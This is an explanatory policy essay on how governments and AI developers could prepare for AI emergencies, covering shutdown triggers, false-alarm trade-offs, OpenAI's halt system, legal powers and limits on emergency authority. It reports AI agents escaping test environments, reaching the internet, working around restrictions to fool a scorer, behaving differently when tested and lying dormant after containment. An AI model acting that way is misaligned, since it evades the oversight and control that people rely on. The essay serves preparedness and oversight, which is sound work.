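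The authorisation reached the regional air defence headquarters at 10:31. Officers there did not pass it to the pilots circling New York and Washington, because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it. The pilots still had orders only to identify suspicious aircraft. At 10:39 Cheney told Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, that he understood the fighters had already brought down a couple of planes. Other fighters, from Andrews Air Force Base, had permission to fire, but it had come through the Secret Service, outside the military chain of command. Neither Cheney nor President Bush knew about the Andrews fighters.

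The officers' hesitation may have been lucky. At about 10:30, people in the shelter heard reports of another hijacked plane a few miles away, and Cheney again gave permission to attack. The aircraft turned out to be a medical helicopter.

An order to "shut down the rogue agents" could leave a data-centre manager as unsure as those officers. The manager would need to know which machines to disconnect, whether to copy their memory first, what to do about a hospital's records on the same machines, and how to check that the order was genuine. Officials can write most of these instructions months earlier and leave blanks for the details.

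The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and panic spread through the world's financial system. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, and Henry Paulson, the treasury secretary, later said they had lacked the legal power to save Lehman. The law let the Federal Reserve lend to almost any firm in "unusual and exigent circumstances," but only against satisfactory collateral, and they said Lehman did not have enough. The day after Lehman filed, the Federal Reserve used the same law to offer the insurer AIG a loan of up to $85 billion.

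The economist Laurence Ball disputes their explanation in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018). He estimates that Lehman could have kept operating with a loan of about $84 billion, and that it had more than enough collateral. He thinks Paulson, who had no legal authority over such loans, effectively made the decision not to lend, partly because he feared criticism for another bailout. Bernanke's side replies that Lehman was insolvent, so a loan would have wasted public money without saving the firm.

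Lehman's assets were losing value so fast that outsiders may never establish what they were worth. But Ball also found no sign that officials had analysed the collateral before deciding it was inadequate, which casts doubt on the claim that the law left them no choice. In an AI emergency, a leader who does not want to confront a developer could also say that the law forbids it. A legal opinion written before the emergency would make that excuse harder to use, and would warn the leader if the law really did forbid it.

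### Writing a trigger

A usable trigger needs an observable sign, a threshold, a named decision-maker, a list of first actions and an expiry time. This invented example deals with an AI agent that escapes from a developer's test.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Observable sign | An AI agent connects to a computer outside its permitted test area |
| Threshold for the developer | Any such connection that nobody authorised in advance |
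| Threshold for the government | At least a 20 per cent chance that the agent is operating on somebody else's computers |
| Decider | The developer's duty safety officer for its own machines; for anything wider, the national security adviser, or a named deputy if the adviser does not answer within 20 minutes |
| First actions | The developer halts the agent, saves its records and telephones a government duty officer; the government warns the owners of affected computers and calls a meeting |
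| Expiry | Government measures lapse after 48 hours unless the decider renews them in writing |

The sign used as a trigger has to appear in somebody's records. If the trigger were "the model has become dangerous," people would spend the first hours arguing about whether it had. The sign also should not depend on what the agent was doing at the time. California's reporting rule missed the Hugging Face break-in on the ground that the break-in began during an evaluation.

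The developer's threshold depends on whether anyone authorised the connection, rather than on whether staff can explain it, because an explanation is too easy to find, as it was for OpenAI's staff on 27 June 2026. The example threshold would have required the company to halt the agents in late May, when a team first saw forbidden internet access. The government might still have heard nothing until July, because there was little evidence before then that the agents were on anyone else's computers.

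The trigger also needs a rule for what to do when staff cannot tell whether an alert is real, so that they do not simply keep waiting. According to CPO Magazine, one of OpenAI's newer safeguards requires the company to shut the process down if an investigator cannot establish within a set time that the alert is a false positive.

Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents are too slow to be a good substitute for a telephone call. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several. California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers allows two days when an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. If the damage doubled every three days, it would grow by nearly 60 per cent in those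 two days.

Developers already have their own written triggers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, accept or reject the recommendation. In August 2026, the company reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking ability (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Reaching that threshold requires action from OpenAI's staff but not from any federal official.

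### False alarms and misses

Suppose a monitoring system produces 1,000 alerts a year, of which 10 are real incidents and 990 are harmless. The system scores each alert, and officials choose the score at which to act. At the low threshold they catch nine real incidents but also act on a tenth of the harmless alerts. At the high threshold they catch six and act on a hundredth of the harmless ones. (All these figures are invented.)

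| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents missed | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 99 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8% | 38% |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one prevents three misses but adds 89 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 30 times as much harm as a false alarm (89 ÷ 3).

If the response is to halt one research job, a false alarm might cost £10,000 and a miss £5 million. Mistakes would then cost about £6 million a year at the low threshold and £20 million at the high one. If the response is to disconnect a whole region's data centres, a false alarm might cost £50 million and a miss £1 billion. Mistakes would then cost about £6 billion a year at the low threshold and £4.5 billion at the high one.

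A government therefore needs at least two triggers, a sensitive one for steps that cause little disruption and a stricter one for steps that cause a lot. The arithmetic leaves out how people react to false alarms. Eleven of every twelve alarms from the sensitive trigger would be false, and people who deal with them every day will probably stop taking them seriously. That is a reason to make the less disruptive steps automatic.

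Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, develops this distinction between automatic and deliberate measures. Circuit-breakers act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that suspend share trading when prices plunge or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. Escalatory measures need authorisation from progressively more senior people, and stay in place until someone verifies that the threat is gone. The mildest measures affect at most one data centre. More severe ones cut networks or shut down groups of data centres. The most severe shut down power and industry, which would cause catastrophic damage, to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for the most severe measures, because a false alarm would then cause a disaster.

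That seems right, but Gruetzemacher also sorts the measures by cause, with circuit-breakers for accidents and escalation for an AI that is deliberately resisting control. In the first hours, officials may not know which they face. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, worked around their restrictions on purpose, but apparently to fool a scorer rather than to escape human control. Waiting for a senior official's permission also does the most harm when an AI is deliberately spreading. Early on, officials can more easily judge whether a step causes little disruption and can be reversed than what an AI intends, so it makes more sense to automate such steps whatever the cause.

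### Playbooks and capabilities

A playbook works well when the emergency resembles the one its writers imagined. For a stolen model running on rented servers in Virginia, it could contain the cloud company's after-hours phone number and a draft warrant application. The same playbook would help much less if the model were running across thousands of home computers.

Capability-based planning starts from what a government must be able to do in many different emergencies. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply it to four kinds of AI threat: loss of control, the concentration of power, biological weapons made with AI's help, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each threat, they choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether a cyberattack is intentional or whether an AI carries it out autonomously, and look for severe scenarios that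 fit the different combinations. This is meant to cover a wide range of futures without guessing which is most likely.

They define a capability as an action on a target, such as containing a model that is already in public use. For each scenario they ask whether the capability would apply, whether a competent government could manage it without preparation, and whether anything could replace it. Then they score how much it would help and how much harm it would do to others. A government can use the scores, for example, to find capabilities that help in most scenarios or only those that could change the outcome of a crisis.

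In a pilot, the researchers judged that 12 of 13 capabilities would generally need preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government that had prepared only half of them might still fail. Mobilising institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every way of using the scores. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a model in use.

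Mengesha and colleagues rightly treat these results as tentative. They had listed 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, and members of their own team gave each of the 13 capabilities rated at most two ratings. Coordination could also be expected to score well, since nearly every emergency calls for some and it does little harm. The result about containment is more useful because it gives governments a reason to prepare more than coordination meetings.

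The method's main omission is guidance on when to use a capability. A government could combine the approaches by building broad capabilities, such as finding every machine that runs a given model, and writing triggers and short playbooks for using them in the first hour. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that AI companies help update the incident playbooks of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. It also recommends preparing policy options for particular AI scenarios, so that officials do not have to draft them under pressure.

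### China's graded system

China has a general emergency system that can accommodate AI incidents. Its emergency law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2025 a new national plan listed AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, among the risks to monitor and prevent. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidance for companies that offer generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

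In China's wider emergency system, the severity of an incident helps determine who takes charge. Counties broadly handle the mildest emergencies, cities the next level, and provinces the two most serious levels, with the national government stepping in if a province cannot cope. A similar system could have spared the European officials in RAND's exercises some of their debate about whether they were in a crisis. But it may work less well for an AI agent than for a flood, because an agent can be in several provinces before anyone has assessed how severe the incident is.

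The AI guidance is also not binding. Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. They propose that regulators require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards at set thresholds, as OpenAI does. This would strengthen prevention and monitoring more than emergency response.

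People can still be afraid to report bad news even with a good reporting system. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computer network that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing. The New York Times found in 2020 that hospitals in Wuhan had deferred to local officials, who kept early Covid-19 cases out of the network. An AI developer's local backers might have similar reasons to keep an incident quiet.

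### What leaders could lawfully order

American and British leaders have several powers they might use against a developer or a data-centre owner, but most of the laws behind them predate modern AI, and lawyers would have to argue that those laws apply.

| Power | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or search warrant (both countries) | Let police seize servers, or make a company stop | Needs a judge and evidence that meets a legal test |
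| Export controls (US) | Bar foreign access to a model | Americans could still run it |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US, 1977) | Block dealings and property in which foreigners have an interest | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Defense Production Act (US, 1950) | Make companies put defence orders first and direct their services and facilities | Congress wrote it to get things made, not to stop them |
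| Communications Act (US, 1934) | Close or take over wired communications | Requires war or the threat of it |
| Civil Contingencies Act (UK, 2004) | Let ministers make temporary laws, including to seize or destroy property | Other laws must be inadequate, and the emergency must threaten serious damage |

American legal powers are better suited to a foreign attack than to a domestic malfunction. When officials suspected foreign access to one of Anthropic's models in June 2026, they could impose export controls the same day. If a model escaped from a laboratory in California with no foreigner involved, the president might have to rely on a court order, a strained reading of an old law, or the company's consent.

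A president also cannot rely on a claim of inherent power to act. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. An AI emergency might be over before any court ruled, and a frightened company would probably obey a presidential order and sue afterward. But a company that doubted the order was legal might delay through the first night while it consulted its lawyers.

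British ministers have broader powers on paper. Under the Civil Contingencies Act they could probably order the owner of a data centre near London to disconnect it, but they could not force a developer in San Francisco to switch off a model there. The danger would have to be serious, and existing law unable to deal with it in time. Speed may also be a problem. Britain relied on public health law rather than this act for Covid-19. On the evening of 23 March 2020 Boris Johnson told people to stay at home, but the regulations that made this enforceable in England did not take effect until 26 March.

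After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November 2026, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The government did not commit to a new law, and Khan objected that "principles are not laws" (*The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, 2026). The most useful law for an emergency would be narrow. It would specify who may order a model or data centre to stop, for how long, and who pays if the order was a mistake. Stan reported in September that US lawmakers were pushing for AI "kill switches" (*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026).

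Even with a clear power to order a shutdown, a government would need a lot of voluntary cooperation. Officials who seize a server can't easily compel an engineer to explain quickly and frankly what a model was doing on it. A contract that pays developers to keep such engineers on call might help more than another power to punish.

### What OpenAI can already halt

OpenAI's central halt system, Control Room, is the best-documented example of a developer's own power to stop its models. The system tracks research jobs, including training, testing and data processing, and works with AI monitors that check the models' reasoning and actions. A monitor can raise an alert or pause a job by itself. When a person or monitor orders a halt, the system marks the job, and the machines reject the job's next request for model output. OpenAI's *Control Room* says this takes no more than 35 seconds from the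 decision. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the delay comes from stored permissions that take time to update, and the company hopes to eliminate it.

If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the machines reject all such requests until it is working again. Gruetzemacher recommends the same principle for circuit-breakers. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI also trains its most capable models without internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

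The 35 seconds start only at the decision to halt. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours. An alert did not lead to the expected halt, according to Olivier (2026) in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*. If staff had taken two and a half hours to decide, the new system would have saved almost no time. The automatic halts and the rule for undecided investigators are therefore at least as important as the speed of the switch.

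A president who calls OpenAI should also know the limits of its shutdown switch. Control Room covers the company's most capable research models, and OpenAI says its public services have separate shutdown arrangements. Control Room can't stop a stolen copy of a model on someone else's computers, or an ordinary program that an agent wrote and left running there. To stop those, officials would need help from the owners of the computers.

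### The White House accord

In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Officials from the Super Intelligence Force have since met the six: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Reuters reports that the minimum control standards are due by 31 January 2027.

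Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This is slightly unfair, since outside auditors go beyond self-policing. But a voluntary accord can't give officials the power to order a shutdown, and a company that signed could withdraw just when the government needed its help. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding when companies signed them.

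The auditors could still be useful in an emergency if the control standards required the right tests. An auditor could order a surprise halt on a Sunday night and time it, check that the company's emergency contact answers the telephone, and confirm that the records a government would need still exist a month later. If the January standards cover only documents and committees, the accord will do little to help a president who has two hours to decide.

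### Calls to Moscow and Beijing

In October 1962, Khrushchev's private offer took about half a day to get from Moscow to the White House. The following year, the two governments set up a direct link for typed messages. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying to the ship and not joining the war. Both leaders wanted to stay out of the fighting, so each had a reason to believe an explanation.

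Washington's attempts to reach Beijing have gone worse. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the Americans to make an emergency landing there. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, telephoned Chinese officials for hours without getting an answer. On 4 February 2023, soon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The two defence ministries had a secure telephone link, set up in 2008, but China refused the call and later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for it.

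Better equipment would not have helped in either case. Chinese officials may be unwilling to speak until their leaders agree on a position, and Beijing sometimes refuses contact in protest. Some Chinese strategists also suspect that a reliable crisis line would encourage American forces to take more risks near China.

The Robot Insurgency players wanted a private channel to Beijing, but a plan that depended on a quick answer would therefore be unwise. A channel on AI could still be worth having if its messages were useful without a reply. For example, Washington could send the addresses of infected machines in China, a way to recognise the agent and a statement that no American agency was directing it. Chinese engineers could check the addresses even if their leaders distrusted the statement. Duty officers with technical training and standing permission to acknowledge such messages could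 handle them. Regular practice would also help, such as the test messages that operators of the Moscow link exchange every hour.

A channel to another government helps least when that government is responsible for the incident. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a channel meant for cyber incidents to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election, but Russian operatives had already stolen Democratic Party emails and arranged their release. Sharing technical details could also show a rival which American networks are weak. Officials can reduce that risk by deciding in advance what they would send. CNAS suggests discussing good practice for AI incidents even with adversaries.

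### Stale plans, gaming and panic

Emergency plans can remain in use after they are out of date. In the mid-2000s, the United States drew up 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues complain that these scenarios continued to shape a list of required capabilities long after the threats had changed. AI plans may be out of date within months. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains its thresholds (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)).

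An old plan may be worse than none if people follow it without thinking, as happened to some extent with Britain's preparations for influenza. But names, telephone numbers and legal powers are easy to check every quarter, and broad capabilities stay useful longer than detailed scenarios. Officials could also revisit the plan after every serious incident or major new model, without waiting for the next scheduled review.

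People can game a trigger once they know the threshold. A developer might define a test so that an escape does not count as one, and a hostile state might keep its attack just below the level that would bring ministers together. Somani and colleagues warn that models may also behave differently when tested. An attacker could set off a trigger deliberately to make a government disconnect its own banks. A halt system that stops everything when it fails is acceptable in a research laboratory, where the loss is mostly time, but could be dangerous in a hospital that depends on an AI service.

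A trigger would be harder to manipulate if it used several signs from different sources. Whoever makes the decision should be free to act before the threshold is reached. For expensive steps, they should also be free not to act once it is reached, if they give written reasons. This discretion gives up some of the certainty that makes triggers attractive, but a rule that nobody may override gives an attacker a reliable way to control the government's response.

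A false alarm can also frighten the public. On 13 January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a ballistic missile warning to people's phones. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because it had no plan for a false alert. Governments should prepare a cancellation message as well as a warning for each AI trigger. Most of the early steps a trigger sets off, such as halting a research job or calling officials to a meeting, need no public announcement.

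### Keeping emergency powers temporary

The most serious objection is that a leader might abuse these powers. A president who can shut down any AI model in an emergency could use that power against a company that had criticised the government, or against a service that opponents relied on during an election. A power to take over a model would be worse, because the president could then use the model. Mengesha and colleagues list the concentration of power as one of their four kinds of AI threat, so a carelessly written law could help cause one of the emergencies it was meant to address.

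Without a law, though, leaders under pressure will improvise, and the limits on improvised powers may be even less clear. A law could require the government to give its reasons to a judge or a committee of legislators within a few days, even if the evidence had to stay secret. Such a requirement would have given someone outside the administration a chance to review the June order to Anthropic.

Time limits on emergency powers vary greatly in strength. British emergency regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them. An American national emergency lasts a year, and the president can renew it without a vote. Presidents kept renewing the emergency Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than forty years. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but usually needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to overcome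 a veto. The law requires Congress to consider such a resolution every six months, but it ignored this duty for decades.

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter system in 2004. A government could use emergency powers alone for a week or two, after which a simple majority of legislators would have to approve them for another two or three months. Further extensions would need majorities of 60, then 70, then 80 per cent. This would make it hard for a governing party to prolong an emergency alone, but it would also let just over a fifth of legislators end the powers while the danger continued.

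Relaxing containment too early is a particularly serious risk with AI. Gruetzemacher warns that if officials do so before removing the threat, the emergency may start over, and that a copy of an AI agent could lie dormant until the machines came back on. A law could deal with this by keeping disconnected machines off until an independent inspector had checked them, even after the power to order new shutdowns had expired. That power would lapse within days unless legislators renewed it. If the government delayed an inspection, the machines' owners could ask a court to order it.
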